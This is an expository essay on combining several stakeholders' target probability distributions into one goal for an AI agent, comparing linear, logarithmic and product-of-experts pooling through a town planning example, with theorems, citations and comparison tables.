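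Most of the literature avoids this problem by defining the rule only for distributions that are positive everywhere, as *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) notes. Lee and colleagues impose the same condition. *Choosing the weights for the logarithmic pooling of probability distributions* (de Carvalho, Villela and colleagues, 2018) uses a standard inequality to show that Z never exceeds one if the weights sum to one, so Z stays finite even with infinitely many outcomes. The proof does not rule out Z being zero, so the targets still need to overlap.

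The usual repair is to put a small floor under every probability. The designer mixes each target with a little of the uniform distribution, so that nobody's probability for any outcome is below, say, 0.01. The two single-minded stakeholders then have targets of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), and their logarithmic pool is (0.476, 0.476, 0.048). The agent now has a goal, although most of the probability is on two buildings that are each unacceptable to one of the stakeholders. Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, does something similar in his example models, each of which mixes a bell curve with a uniform distribution. A single model can then lower a data point's probability but cannot reduce it to zero.

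A floor also weakens genuine vetoes, by more than its size suggests. With a floor of one in a thousand, the sports ground that stakeholder 2 tried to block gets a probability of about 8 per cent. With a floor of one in a million it still gets 0.3 per cent, because pooling two people's distributions with equal weights takes the square root of each probability. The designer could leave real zeros for a short list of outcomes and apply the floor to everything else, but someone would again have to choose the list.

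### When everyone wants the same thing

If two people both have the target (0.80, 0.02, 0.18), both the linear and the logarithmic pool return it unchanged. The product of experts squares each number and rescales, which gives (0.951, 0.001, 0.048). On a hundred sites, they would get about five parks instead of the eighteen they both wanted. As Elkin and Pettigrew explain, multiplying identical distributions raises them to the sum of the exponents, so unanimous targets are sure to stay unchanged only if the exponents sum to one. The effect grows with the size of the group, and ten people with this target would leave the park a chance of about one in three million.

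This sharpening is correct when the distributions are independent evidence about a fact. Suppose the ground under a site is clay, rock or sand, and an engineer considers all three equally likely before testing. Two independent tests each give probabilities of 0.80 for clay, 0.02 for rock and 0.18 for sand. Each test alone favours clay over sand by a factor of 0.80/0.18, or about 4.4, so the two together favour it by 4.4 squared, or about 20. The engineer should be 95 per cent sure of clay. Averaging the results would leave that probability at 80 per cent, even though the second test confirmed the first.

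Shared wishes do not work like this, because the two residents have not separately measured a hidden fact about what should be built on the site. If stakeholder 1 learns that her neighbour also wants an 80 per cent chance of a sports ground, that gives her no reason to want 95. Vojnović draws the same distinction between beliefs about the state of the world and preferences, for which there is no ground truth to estimate. Agreement would be evidence if the stated wishes were noisy reports of something common to everyone, such as what the residents would all want after living with each building for a year. But the reports would also have to be independent, and reports from neighbours who have read the same leaflet are not.

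Sharpening is easier to defend if the numbers express strength of preference. The product of experts adds up everyone's rewards but counts the entropy bonus only once, so the agent gives up less reward for variety as more people have a stake in the decision. With twenty residents, ten of each type, the product gives the park a probability of 99.8 per cent, while the logarithmic pool stays at 41.6 per cent. Both groups would prefer a guaranteed park to either lottery, and the product comes close to guaranteeing it. The objection is that the number of people sets the temperature. Without anyone having decided that the two cases should differ, the agent would follow the ranking almost exactly for a town of twenty but often depart from it for a household of two.

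### Dividing out the baseline

If the targets come from rewards, each one includes the shared baseline q0, so the plain product of n targets also raises the baseline to the power n. Suppose the baseline gives the site a probability of 0.25 of becoming a sports ground, 0.25 of becoming a library and 0.5 of becoming a park. Two residents who don't care about the decision would both leave their targets at (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The plain product of these targets, after normalizing, is (0.167, 0.167, 0.667), so the park becomes more likely although neither resident wanted that.

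The repair is to multiply only what each stakeholder has added to the baseline:

p_corr(x) ∝ q0(x) Π [p_i(x)/q0(x)] ∝ q0(x) exp(Σ r_i(x)/β_i)

For the two residents without wishes, every ratio is one and the result is the baseline. Koliander and colleagues call this rule multiplicative pooling and show that it is the correct way to combine beliefs when the agents started from the same prior q0 and then made observations that are independent given the true state. Each belief is the prior multiplied by that agent's evidence, so dividing by the prior isolates the evidence, and the combined belief includes the prior only once. With infinitely many outcomes, dividing by very small baseline values can produce a result that cannot be normalised, so they require the ratios p_i/q0 to be bounded.

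The correction does not remove the sharpening. In the town the baseline is uniform, so dividing by it changes nothing after rescaling, and multiplying the targets of two people who each have (0.80, 0.02, 0.18) still gives (0.951, 0.001, 0.048).

The corrected product handles people who have no preference well. If stakeholder 1's only neighbour is indifferent, with a target of one third for each building, the corrected product leaves stakeholder 1's target at (0.80, 0.02, 0.18). The equally weighted logarithmic pool flattens it to (0.61, 0.10, 0.29), because it treats indifference the same as a wish for equal chances. No fixed set of exponents can both prevent this flattening and avoid sharpening shared wishes. For an indifferent neighbour to have no effect, stakeholder 1's exponent must be one, and the neighbour's must also be one in case stakeholder 1 is the indifferent one. The exponents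 then sum to two, which sharpens the wishes they share. Koliander and colleagues' most general version allows any exponents and adjusts the power of the baseline to match, so a designer can choose a compromise between the two properties.

The choice again depends on what the numbers mean. A uniform target could mean that a person has no preference, in which case it should not dilute anyone else's preference. It could also mean that the person wants all three buildings to get equal shares, and then the corrected product leaves out a wish that the logarithmic pool includes.

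### What Hinton designed the product for

Hinton wanted to model complicated data such as images and sentences. A mixture of simple models, which is a linear pool, cannot be sharper than the models in it. Hinton gives the example of pictures of faces, which take about 35 numbers to describe. Each model in a mixture would have to be vague to cover them all, so the mixture would be vague too. In a product, each model can enforce one constraint and be vague about everything else. For sentences, one model could enforce tense agreement and another could enforce number agreement between subject and verb. The product gives a low probability to any sentence that violates either constraint, and it is sharp because the constraints are about different things.

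In some groups, each stakeholder cares about a different part of the decision. Suppose the town has chosen a library and still has to settle its closing time and building material. One resident wants early closing with probability 0.9 and has no view on brick or timber. Another wants brick with probability 0.9 and does not mind when the library closes. The product of experts gives early closing 0.9 and brick 0.9, so each resident gets what she asked for. The logarithmic pool takes the square root of each target before multiplying, which lowers both figures to 0.75 even though nobody opposed either wish.

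The residents who want different buildings on one site do not fit this pattern, because each has stated a complete wish about the same thing. Hinton also trains his models together until their product matches a set of data, so any excess sharpness worsens the fit and training corrects it. Stakeholders, however, write their targets separately, and there is no data for the combined target to match. For models trained separately, Hinton says the designer needs to raise them to fractional powers before multiplying them, which is a step from the plain product towards the logarithmic pool.

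### Compromises that neither person wants

The park is a good compromise because each stakeholder clearly prefers it to the other's favourite. But multiplication also produces compromises when the middle option is a mistake. Suppose the site becomes a park, and the council has to place a footpath near an old oak. Let x be how many metres east of the oak the path runs, with negative values meaning west. One stakeholder's target is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred at −2 with a variance of 1, and the other's is the same curve centred at 2.

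Apart from constants, the logarithms of the two targets are −(x + 2)²/2 and −(x − 2)²/2, and their average is −(x² + 4)/2. The logarithmic pool is therefore a normal distribution centred at 0 with a variance of 1. Its most likely position for the path is straight through the oak, where each stakeholder's density is only exp(−2), or 13.5 per cent, of its peak. The probability that the path is within a metre of the oak is 68 per cent under the pool, compared with 16 per cent under each stakeholder's own target. The product of experts adds the logarithms instead of averaging them, which gives a normal distribution with the same centre and a variance of 1/2, and raises this probability to 84 per cent. The linear pool keeps the two peaks, and the probability stays at 16 per cent.

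Multiplying bell curves always produces a single peak. A normal density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere, and a weighted sum of such logarithms does too. *LLM-Prior* (2025) reports a theorem that logarithmic pooling is the only rule that always preserves log-concavity. The plain product also preserves it, for the same reason, so the claim can only hold within a narrower class of rules. A single peak is attractive to people who want one clear decision, and for the two office workers who prefer 18 and 24 degrees, it would be at 21.

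Whether the middle is a mistake depends on what the stakeholders know and what they mean by their targets. If the targets express strengths of preference, each person rates the oak two units below their own favourite position and the other person's favourite eight units below. A path through the oak is then better for both of them than a coin toss between the two sides, which would average four units below each person's favourite. If that seems absurd, the targets are wrong, because a bell curve cannot be lower at x = 0 than at the positions on both sides of it. If both stakeholders had given the area around the trunk a probability near zero, multiplication would have kept the path away from it. Under the frequency reading, the targets could be accurate and the result would still be bad, because both people asked for positions near the middle to be rare and the pool makes them the most common.

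The pooled target also does not show how far apart the stakeholders were. If one curve were centred at −10 and the other at 10, the logarithmic pool would still be centred at 0 with a variance of 1, as before. Only Z would change, falling from 0.135 to about 2 × 10⁻²². A designer can therefore treat a very small Z as a warning before giving the pooled target to an agent, but someone would still have to check whether the middle is an acceptable compromise, such as a comfortable office temperature, or an obstacle, such as a tree.

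## Which properties each rule keeps and breaks

Statisticians and philosophers usually compare pooling rules by listing requirements that a good rule should meet and working out which rules meet them. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that this lets people argue about one requirement at a time instead of accepting or rejecting a whole formula. Nearly all the requirements come from work on pooling beliefs. Dietrich and List distinguish epistemic reasons for a requirement, which concern evidence and truth, from procedural ones, which concern whether the result represents people fairly. Unlike a belief, a target distribution can't be accurate or inaccurate, so a requirement that rests on evidence needs a new justification before it applies to goals.

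### Unanimity and agreement on zero

Unanimity requires identical targets to stay unchanged when pooled. The linear and logarithmic pools meet this requirement, but the product of experts does not, because it sharpens shared targets. For beliefs, how the group's probability should differ from a shared one depends on the probabilities people started with. Dietrich (2004), in *Opinion pooling under asymmetric information*, considers two people who each assign a hypothesis a probability of 75 per cent after seeing separate evidence. If both started at 50 per cent, the group's probability should be 90 per cent, because both pieces of evidence favour the hypothesis. If both started at 90 per cent, it should be 50 per cent, because both pieces of evidence count against the hypothesis.

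The product with the baseline divided out applies the same calculation to goals. Suppose the baseline gives the park 90 per cent and two residents each have a target of 75 per cent. The rule then gives the park 50 per cent. If the targets are frequencies, this is plainly wrong, because neither resident asked for fewer than 75 parks in a hundred. The result makes more sense if the targets express strength of preference, because both residents want to move away from the park relative to the baseline, and their combined preference for doing so is stronger than either one's alone.

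A stricter requirement is that when all stakeholders give a single outcome the same probability, the combined distribution must give it that probability too. Both stakeholders in the town give the park 0.18, and only the linear pool keeps it at 0.18. Elkin and Pettigrew note that no multiplicative rule always preserves this kind of agreement.

All three rules respect agreement on zero. If nobody gives any probability to a car park, the average and the product are both zero. This is perhaps the easiest requirement to defend for goals, since an agent has no reason to produce something that no stakeholder wants. But the multiplicative rules can give zero to something everybody wants. Suppose stakeholder 1's target is (0.5, 0, 0.5) and stakeholder 2's is (0, 0.5, 0.5). Each wants a 50% chance that the site becomes something other than a park. The logarithmic pool and the product make the park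 certain, because each of the other outcomes gets a zero from one of them. The linear pool gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.5).

### Merging and splitting outcomes

The council might decide to choose only between a park and a facility, where "facility" covers both the sports ground and the library. Merging the two outcomes means adding their probabilities. A rule has the merging property, which statisticians call the marginalisation property, if merging before pooling gives the same answer as merging afterwards. The linear pool has this property because adding and averaging give the same result in either order.

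If the council merges first, both original targets become 0.82 for a facility and 0.18 for a park. The logarithmic pool doesn't change identical targets, so the park gets 0.18. If the council pools first, the park gets 0.416. The gap is wider for the product of experts, which gives the park 0.046 if the council merges first and 0.503 if it pools first.

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, a forum post, discusses a similar case devised by Alex Mennen, in which three experts consider outcomes A, B and C. The logarithmic pool of their distributions gives A a different probability if B and C are first merged into "not A". The post attributes the difference to the merging, on the grounds that evidence about three outcomes has no unique summary as evidence about two. Mennen replied that the inconsistency comes entirely from the experts' disagreement about how "not A" divides between B and C. The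 town example supports his explanation, because the stakeholders agree on 0.82 for a facility but disagree sharply about which one, and merging hides that disagreement.

Splitting an outcome has the opposite effect, and a formula shows how large it is. Suppose stakeholder i divides an outcome's probability among several variants, giving variant k a share s_ik. The logarithmic pool's score for the outcome, before rescaling, is then multiplied by

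Σ_k Π_i (s_ik)^(w_i)

This factor is one if everybody divides the outcome in the same proportions and less than one otherwise. So splitting an outcome never raises its share of the logarithmic pool, and lowers it only when people disagree about the variants' relative proportions.

Suppose the park could have either a dog run or a quiet garden. If stakeholder 1 gives these variants 0.17 and 0.01, and stakeholder 2 gives them 0.01 and 0.17, the factor is 0.46 and the park's total share drops from 0.416 to 0.246. If both stakeholders give each variant 0.09, the factor is 1 and the share stays at 0.416. The linear pool gives the park 0.18 in every case.

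Under the product of experts, splitting an outcome into variants changes its share even if nobody cares how the variants differ, as when two versions of the park differ only in the colour of the benches. With n stakeholders, an even split into two variants multiplies the outcome's total score by 2 × (1/2)^n. For two people this halves the score and cuts the park's share from 0.503 to 0.336. In the town of twenty, with ten residents of each type, it cuts the share from 99.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Dividing out the baseline keeps the share unchanged, provided the designer also splits the park's baseline probability between the variants.

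The same problem arises when outcomes lie on a continuous scale. Suppose two residents would accept any pond radius between 1 and 10 metres and spread their probability evenly over that range. The product of their targets has a median radius of 5.5 metres. If they state the same wishes in terms of area, the product's median corresponds to a radius of 3.2 metres. The medians differ because converting a density from one scale to another multiplies it by a correction factor, and the product includes this factor twice. In the discussion under the post, Mennen shows that averaging the logarithms of the densities includes it only once, so the logarithmic pool gives 5.5 metres on either scale.

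How much the merging property matters again depends on what the numbers mean. Under the frequency reading, a town that wants parks on 18 of its 100 sites should get 18, however the council labels the other 82. The property also protects against manipulation. Dietrich and List point out that if the pooled probability of an event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, nobody can change it by adding other events to the agenda or removing them. Without that protection, an official who dislikes parks could ask residents first to choose between a facility and a park, and then to choose which facility. Applied in these two stages, the logarithmic pool gives (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), the same as the linear pool.

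If the numbers express strength of preference, the merging property has a serious drawback. If both residents of a second town have the target (0.41, 0.41, 0.18), everybody in both towns gives the park 0.18 and the two facilities a total of 0.82. A rule with the merging property must then give the park the same share in both towns. But the park is a compromise only in the first town, where the residents dislike each other's favourites. A rule that raises the park's share for that reason can't have the merging property.

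A designer who uses the logarithmic pool therefore has to choose the list of outcomes carefully. A reasonable approach is to keep splitting outcomes until nobody disagrees about the proportions within any of them, because further splits then change nothing. By this test, if the residents care that much about dogs, 0.246 is a better figure for the park than 0.416, because the single label "park" hid a disagreement.

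### Why only averaging has the merging property

János Aczél and Carl Wagner in 1980, and Kevin McConway in 1981, proved that linear pools are the only rules that combine consistent merging with unanimity. Dietrich and List state the theorem with four conditions: there are at least three outcomes; the rule accepts every possible combination of distributions; if all the distributions are identical, the rule returns that distribution; and the pooled probability of any event (any set of outcomes) depends only on the probabilities that individuals assign to that event. The last condition is called eventwise independence.

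McConway proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to the merging property. If we merge all the outcomes outside any event E into one, each person's distribution contains only a probability for E and one for the remainder. If merging doesn't affect the pool, the pooled probability of E can therefore depend only on the probabilities people assign to E. Conversely, if it depends only on those, merging the other outcomes can't change it.

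The rest of the argument is short. Let E and F be events that do not overlap and that leave at least one outcome over. Write x for the list of probabilities that the stakeholders give E, y for the list they give F, and D_E(x) for the pooled probability of E. Pooled probabilities have to add up, so

D_E(x) + D_F(y) = D_EF(x + y)

where EF is the event that E or F happens. Unanimity implies that D_F is zero when everybody gives F zero. Setting y to zero then shows that D_E and D_EF are the same function, and the same reasoning applies to F, so one function D serves for every event. It satisfies D(x) + D(y) = D(x + y) and always lies between zero and one. The only functions like that are weighted sums, D(x) = Σ w_i x_i, with no negative weights. Since D must be one when everybody gives an event probability one, the weights sum to one.

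The proof requires the third outcome to hold the probability not assigned to E or F. With only two outcomes, the only remaining constraint is D(x) + D(1 − x) = 1, which the logarithmic pool also satisfies.

Because of the theorem, a designer also can't just give people more say over the outcomes that affect them most. Suppose stakeholder 2, who lives beside the site, gets a weight of 0.9 for the sports ground and 0.5 for everything else. The averages are 0.098, 0.41 and 0.18, which sum to 0.688 rather than 1. The designer could rescale them, but the park's share would then depend on what people think of the sports ground, which would break the merging property.

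One objection to eventwise independence is that it covers artificial events. Dietrich and List see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on the members' probabilities for that combination. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* therefore drops the assumption that the agenda includes every combination of events, and still characterises linear pooling for more general agendas. *Consensus in Motion* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the result to lists of propositions. The list must contain more than four propositions that are neither certain nor impossible, and it must not consist only of a chain of propositions, each implying the next, and their negations. The result also requires a stronger form of unanimity, in which the group's judgments must be consistent with a statement being certain if everybody's judgments are. Restricting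 the agenda to natural questions therefore does not usually allow rules other than linear pooling.

### When an option disappears

Suppose a survey finds that the site is too small for a sports ground. An agent that minimises reverse KL does best by dropping that outcome and rescaling the rest of its target to sum to 1. This keeps the ranking of the remaining plans the same, because for every plan that never produces a sports ground, the divergences from the old and rescaled targets differ by the same constant. Stakeholder 1's target becomes 0.10 for the library and 0.90 for the park, and Stakeholder 2's becomes 0.816 and 0.184.

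The logarithmic pool gives the library 0.413 whether the agent rescales before or after pooling, because removing the sports ground does not change the ratio of the library's score (0.126) to the park's (0.18). For the same reason, the product of experts gives the library 0.331 in either order.

The linear pool's result depends on whether the agent rescales the stakeholders' targets before or after pooling them. If it rescales first, the library gets the average of 0.10 and 0.816, which is 0.458, so the park is more likely. If it pools first, the library gets 0.41/(0.41 + 0.18), or 0.695, which makes it more than twice as likely as the park.

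A formula due to Howard Raiffa, which Elkin and Pettigrew prove, explains the difference. Pooling first and then rescaling is equivalent to averaging the rescaled targets with new weights, each proportional to the old weight times the probability that the person had given to the options that remain. Stakeholder 1 had given them only 0.20, while stakeholder 2 had given them 0.98. Her effective weight is therefore

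(0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.17

instead of 0.5.

This shift can be good for forecasts. In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, Daniel and Fang are equally expert on a horse called Sugar. Daniel thinks it very likely that Sugar won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks it very unlikely. When the newspaper reports that Sugar won, Daniel has the better track record, so his forecast for today's race should probably count for more. This justification doesn't apply to goals. The survey doesn't show that stakeholder 1 was wrong to want a sports ground. She has lost her favourite outcome, and pooling first also takes away two thirds of her influence over what replaces it.

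This matters for any agent that works for a long time while budgets, laws or physical conditions change its options. If the agent computes a linear pool once and discards the original targets, each lost option gives more influence to the people who cared least about it. The designer can prevent this by keeping everyone's target and averaging the rescaled versions whenever the options change. An agent with a logarithmic pool needs only the pooled target. Dietrich and List warn that when the order matters, somebody can influence the result by choosing when to reveal information. For example, an official who wants the library and already knows that the site is too small would benefit from withholding that information until the targets have been averaged.

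With the linear pool, updating before or after pooling sometimes gives the same result. Under a 1964 theorem by Albert Madansky, which Elkin and Pettigrew state for two people, the two orders give an outcome the same probability only if one person has all the weight, both gave the same probability to the remaining options, or both give the outcome the same probability given those options. If the park became impossible instead of the sports ground, the order would not matter, since both stakeholders gave it 0.18. Gordienko and colleagues prove that linear pooling is consistent for groups of any size as long as all the new information concerns a "common ground" of propositions to which everybody gives the same probability. Everybody still agrees on these probabilities after each update, so the result extends to a sequence of updates.

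Rescaling keeps stakeholder 1's preference for the park over the library at nine to one after the sports ground is removed, which assumes that losing one option doesn't change how she weighs the others. Under the strength-of-preference reading, this is right if her rewards for the two remaining options have not changed. But if she chose her numbers to describe a balanced mix for the town, she might want a different balance once one part is missing. For example, she might want more parks than rescaling gives her, because children could at least play football there. No pooling rule can derive the new balance from her original target, so the agent should ask her again if it can.

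### Counting a shared reason once

Removing an option multiplies its probability by zero, which is an extreme case of reweighting. A milder reweighting multiplies each outcome's probability by some positive number L(x) and rescales. For beliefs, L(x) is the likelihood, the probability of the new evidence if x were true. A pooling rule is externally Bayesian if applying the same L to everyone's distribution before pooling gives the same result as applying it to the pooled distribution. In *Jeffrey conditioning and external Bayesianity*, Wagner (2010) traces the property to Madansky's 1964 work.

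For goals, L can represent a reason that applies to everybody. Suppose the sports ground would need an expensive new road, and the council decides to halve its probability relative to the other options. Either the stakeholders adjust their own targets before they are combined, or the agent adjusts the combined target. In the logarithmic pool, the sports ground drops from 0.292 to 0.171 either way. The linear pool gives it 0.338 if the stakeholders make the adjustment and 0.258 if the agent does. The product gives it 0.076 and 0.142, respectively.

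The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian because its weights sum to one. If every target is multiplied by the same factor L(x), the pool is multiplied by L(x) raised to the sum of the weights, which is L(x). In the product of experts, the exponents sum to n, so a reason shared by n people counts n times. Elkin and Pettigrew count all multiplicative rules as externally Bayesian because their definition covers only ruling out outcomes. In that case every L(x) is zero or one, and raising it to a positive power doesn't change it. The product fails Dietrich and List's definition, which allows any positive likelihoods.

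The product has a different property, which Dietrich and List call individualwise Bayesianity. The result is the same whether one person takes account of a reason before pooling or the whole group does so afterwards. If only stakeholder 1 halves her probability for the sports ground, the product gives 0.142, the same as halving the pooled probability. The logarithmic pool gives 0.226, because it gives her adjustment a weight of only one half.

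Dietrich and List prove that, if all the distributions are positive everywhere, the only rules with this property multiply the individual distributions together and then by a fixed distribution, P0. The proof starts with a group whose distributions are all uniform and defines P0 as the rule's output for that group. Reweighting the first person's uniform distribution by L = p_1 turns it into p_1. By the property, the pool changes by the same factor, so it becomes proportional to P0 p_1. Repeating this for each person gives P0 p_1 p_2 ... p_n. If uniform distributions must have a uniform pool, P0 drops out and the rule is the plain product of experts. The version with the baseline divided out is also in this family, with P0 proportional to q0 to the power 1 − n.

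For beliefs, the choice between these two properties depends on whether people share their information. Dietrich and List recommend external Bayesianity when everybody has the same evidence, and individualwise Bayesianity when each person has private evidence beyond a fixed common background. The choice is roughly similar for goals. The town pays for the road once, so the cost should count once even if every resident mentions it. If the objection to the sports ground is noise in each resident's garden, there are n separate harms, and adding them up is reasonable. Residents will rarely say whether their numbers reflect shared or personal reasons.

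Genest (1984), in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups*, shows that the logarithmic pool is the only externally Bayesian rule "under certain regularity conditions". Without those conditions, other rules can also be externally Bayesian. Rules that score each outcome using only the stakeholders' probabilities for that outcome, and then rescale the scores, show where the geometric form comes from. When both stakeholders halve the sports ground's probability, rescaling their probabilities to sum to one divides stakeholder 1's numbers by 0.60 and stakeholder 2's by 0.99. These divisors must not affect the pool, so dividing all of one person's numbers by a constant must change every score by the same factor. With three or more outcomes, and leaving aside badly behaved functions, only a product of powers does this. For L to count exactly once, the powers must sum to one.

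Without such conditions, the weights can vary with the distributions. Reweighting everybody by the same L multiplies the ratio p_1(x)/p_2(x) by the same constant for every outcome x. A rule could therefore base the weights on how these ratios vary across outcomes, for example by giving less weight to people whose targets are far from everyone else's, and still be externally Bayesian. Dietrich and List regard the extra conditions that exclude these rules as technical and not compelling in themselves. The theorems also do not determine what the weights should be. Dietrich quotes a 1986 review by Genest and James Zidek, which found that nobody could give definite guidance on how to choose or interpret the weights.

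### Why no rule can merge and condition consistently

The linear pool has the merging property but gives inconsistent answers when an option disappears, while the logarithmic pool stays consistent in that case but lacks the merging property. No rule can have both properties if there are at least three outcomes, the rule accepts every combination of targets and leaves unanimous targets unchanged, and no single person always decides. Elkin and Pettigrew derive this from the two older results.

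The town is enough to prove it. By the Aczél–Wagner–McConway theorem, merging and unanimity together force the rule to be a linear pool. If nobody is a dictator, somebody has a weight w strictly between zero and one. Give that person stakeholder 1's target and everybody else stakeholder 2's. When the sports ground disappears, pooling first changes the person's effective weight from w to

0.20w / [0.20w + 0.98(1 − w)]

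which is smaller than w for every w between zero and one. The two targets disagree about the library among the remaining options, so the change in weight changes the answer. The only linear pools that escape are those where w is zero or one for everybody, which makes one person a dictator. If there are more than three outcomes, everyone can give the extra ones zero and the argument is the same.

In another paper, Genest found that two intuitively appealing axioms of group rationality can lead to a consensus that ignores every opinion but one. The conflict disappears when there are only two outcomes, because the only possible merge combines the whole list, and removing one option leaves no choice. The logarithmic pool then has both properties. With three outcomes, giving up unanimity does not obviously help, since the product of experts gives it up and still lacks the merging property.

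Elkin and Pettigrew describe a way to avoid this problem for beliefs, which is to let the group hold a set of distributions instead of a single one. If the set contains all weighted averages of the members' distributions, merging before conditioning gives the same result as merging after. A set containing only the members' own distributions also preserves independence. But if an agent's goal is a set containing both stakeholders' targets, the agent again has two divergences for each plan and no way to choose between plans that favour different people.

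The designer therefore has to decide which inconsistency does less harm. If the targets are shares of many sites, it makes sense to use the linear pool, which merges outcomes consistently, and recalculate the average from the original targets whenever an option disappears. If the targets express strength of preference, consistency when options change is more useful, and the designer can settle the list of outcomes in advance.

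### Separate issues and independence

Many decisions involve several issues. For example, a decision about the library's closing time and building material has four possible outcomes, since the library can close early or late and be built of brick or timber. Suppose both residents treat the issues as independent, so each resident's probability for a combination is the product of her probabilities for its parts. Resident 1 gives early closing and brick a probability of 0.9 each, while resident 2 gives them 0.1 each.

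The linear pool gives early closing 0.5 and brick 0.5. Early closing with brick gets ½(0.81) + ½(0.01) = 0.41, although independent issues would give 0.25. The difference has a simple formula. If stakeholder 1 has weight w and gives the two events probabilities a and b, and stakeholder 2 gives them c and d, the linear pool's joint probability exceeds the product of its separate probabilities by

w(1 − w)(a − c)(b − d)

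which is 0.16 here. It is zero only if one person has all the weight or the two agree about at least one of the events, which is the condition that Elkin and Pettigrew report.

The multiplicative rules preserve independence in this case. If each target p_i(x, y) is a factor for x times a factor for y, then so is the product of the targets raised to powers. Both the logarithmic pool and the product of experts give each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25.

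With the linear pool, each resident has a 41 per cent chance of getting their preferred result on both issues. They win one issue each only 18 per cent of the time, compared with half the time under the multiplicative rules. Keeping the issues independent is also more convenient for the agent, which can then pool and pursue each one separately if its actions on one don't affect the other. The linear pool links the choices, which is better if the parts of one person's plan only make sense in combination, but a resident with such a plan would not have stated a target in which the issues are independent.

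The multiplicative rules have this advantage only for issues that together define the outcomes. Dietrich and List report, from work by Wagner and Genest, that every non-dictatorial linear, geometric or multiplicative rule can break the independence of some pair of events. For example, suppose a brick library that closes early can have either a clock or a mural on its front wall, while the other three combinations of closing time and material have only one version each. Both residents give every combination 0.25, so they treat closing time and material as independent. One resident splits the 0.25 for early closing with brick into 0.24 for the clock and 0.01 for the mural, and the other does the reverse. Because they disagree about the wall, that combination gets only 0.116 in the logarithmic pool. Early closing and brick each get 0.410, so the combination would get 0.168 if they were independent.

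For beliefs, Elkin and Pettigrew object to such failures because a group that creates a correlation none of its members accepts may take a set of bets that is certain to lose money. That argument does not apply to goals, because a target distribution does not commit anybody to betting odds. Dietrich and List would preserve only the independences that reflect causal structure, not those that arise from numerical coincidence. By the same standard, a designer could require independence between the closing time and the material if the town decides them separately, and ignore coincidental independences among other events.

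The table below compares the three rules, using equal weights and the two original targets unless it says otherwise.

| Property | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Product of experts | Is it wanted for goals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical targets stay unchanged | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, for shares and lotteries |
| An outcome to which everyone gives zero stays at zero | Yes | Yes, if the pool exists | Yes, if the pool exists | Yes |
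| The park keeps its agreed 0.18 | Yes | No: 0.416 | No: 0.503 | For shares, but not for compromises |
| Park's share if the other two outcomes are merged first | 0.18, unchanged | 0.18 instead of 0.416 | 0.046 instead of 0.503 | For shares, but not for compromises |
| Park's share after an even split | 0.18, unchanged | 0.416, unchanged | 0.336, unless the baseline is divided out | Yes |
| Park's share after a disputed split | 0.18, unchanged | 0.246 | 0.096 | Depends on whether the dispute should count |
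| Library's share without the sports ground, rescaling first / pooling first | 0.458 / 0.695 | 0.413 / 0.413 | 0.331 / 0.331 | Yes, if options may change |
| A reason shared by everyone counts once | No | Yes | No: it counts n times | Yes, for a single common cost |
| One person's reason counts as much as if the group applied it | No | No: it counts in proportion to her weight | Yes | Yes, for separate personal harms |
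| Separate issues stay independent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the town decides them separately |
| Any two independent events stay independent | No | No | No | Rarely |

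## What an agent with limited control does with the pooled goal

An agent that can produce any distribution reproduces the pooled target whichever direction of KL divergence it minimizes, because both are zero only when its distribution equals the target. Few real agents have that much control. Conkey and Hermans (2020), in *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, study robots whose movements never turn out exactly as intended. Their planner predicts the distribution of places where the robot will end up and chooses actions that bring this distribution as close as possible to a goal distribution. In one experiment, the goal covered many poses for grasping an object, some out of the arm's reach, and the planner found reachable ones without a separate reachability check.

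Suppose the town's agent can decide only which of two committees will handle the site. The buildings committee would choose the sports ground, library and park with probabilities (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and the parks committee would choose them with probabilities (0.20, 0.20, 0.60). Neither distribution matches the linear pool (0.41, 0.41, 0.18) or the logarithmic pool (0.292, 0.292, 0.416), so the agent has to choose the committee that comes closer to the pooled goal.

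### Why one pooled target is enough

One way to choose is to add up the stakeholders' dissatisfaction. If reverse KL measures dissatisfaction, the weighted total for any achieved distribution q is

Σ_i w_i KL(q||p_i) = Σ_x q(x) log q(x) − Σ_x q(x) Σ_i w_i log p_i(x)

The term with log q(x) appears only once because the weights sum to one. The inner sum at the end is the logarithm of the weighted product of the targets, and that product equals Z times the logarithmic pool. Substituting log Z + log p_log(x) for the inner sum makes the total equal to KL(q||p_log) − log Z, the identity already used for the logarithmic pool.

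If forward KL measures dissatisfaction, q appears only inside a logarithm, and the total is

Σ_i w_i KL(p_i||q) = −Σ_i w_i H(p_i) − Σ_x p_lin(x) log q(x)

Adding and subtracting the entropy of the linear pool turns this into

Σ_i w_i KL(p_i||q) = KL(p_lin||q) + H(p_lin) − Σ_i w_i H(p_i)

The last two terms do not depend on q. In the town they come to 1.0398 − 0.5654 = 0.474, while −log Z is 0.837.

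An agent with limited control needs the full identity, because it has to rank distributions other than the best one. *Waste Not, Want Not* (2025) gives the reverse-KL proof for equal weights, to justify a way of combining distributions in text generation, and *Arithmetic Average Density Fusion* (2021) proves a rearranged version of the forward-KL identity. Other proofs locate only the best distribution. Koliander and colleagues outline a proof that sets a lower bound on the average reverse KL and shows that only the logarithmic pool reaches it. *Robust Multi-Agent Target Tracking in Intermittent Communication Environments via Analytical Belief Merging* (2026) finds the same minimum with calculus.

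The identities hold for every q, so whatever plans the agent has, it can minimize total reverse KL by pursuing the logarithmic pool or total forward KL by pursuing the linear pool. The two committees show how much this choice matters.

| | Buildings committee | Parks committee |
|---|---|---|
| Stakeholders' average reverse KL | 1.083 | 0.906 |
| Reverse KL from the logarithmic pool | 0.246 | 0.069 |
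| Stakeholders' average forward KL | 0.504 | 0.846 |
| Forward KL from the linear pool | 0.029 | 0.372 |
| Reverse KL from the linear pool | 0.025 | 0.435 |

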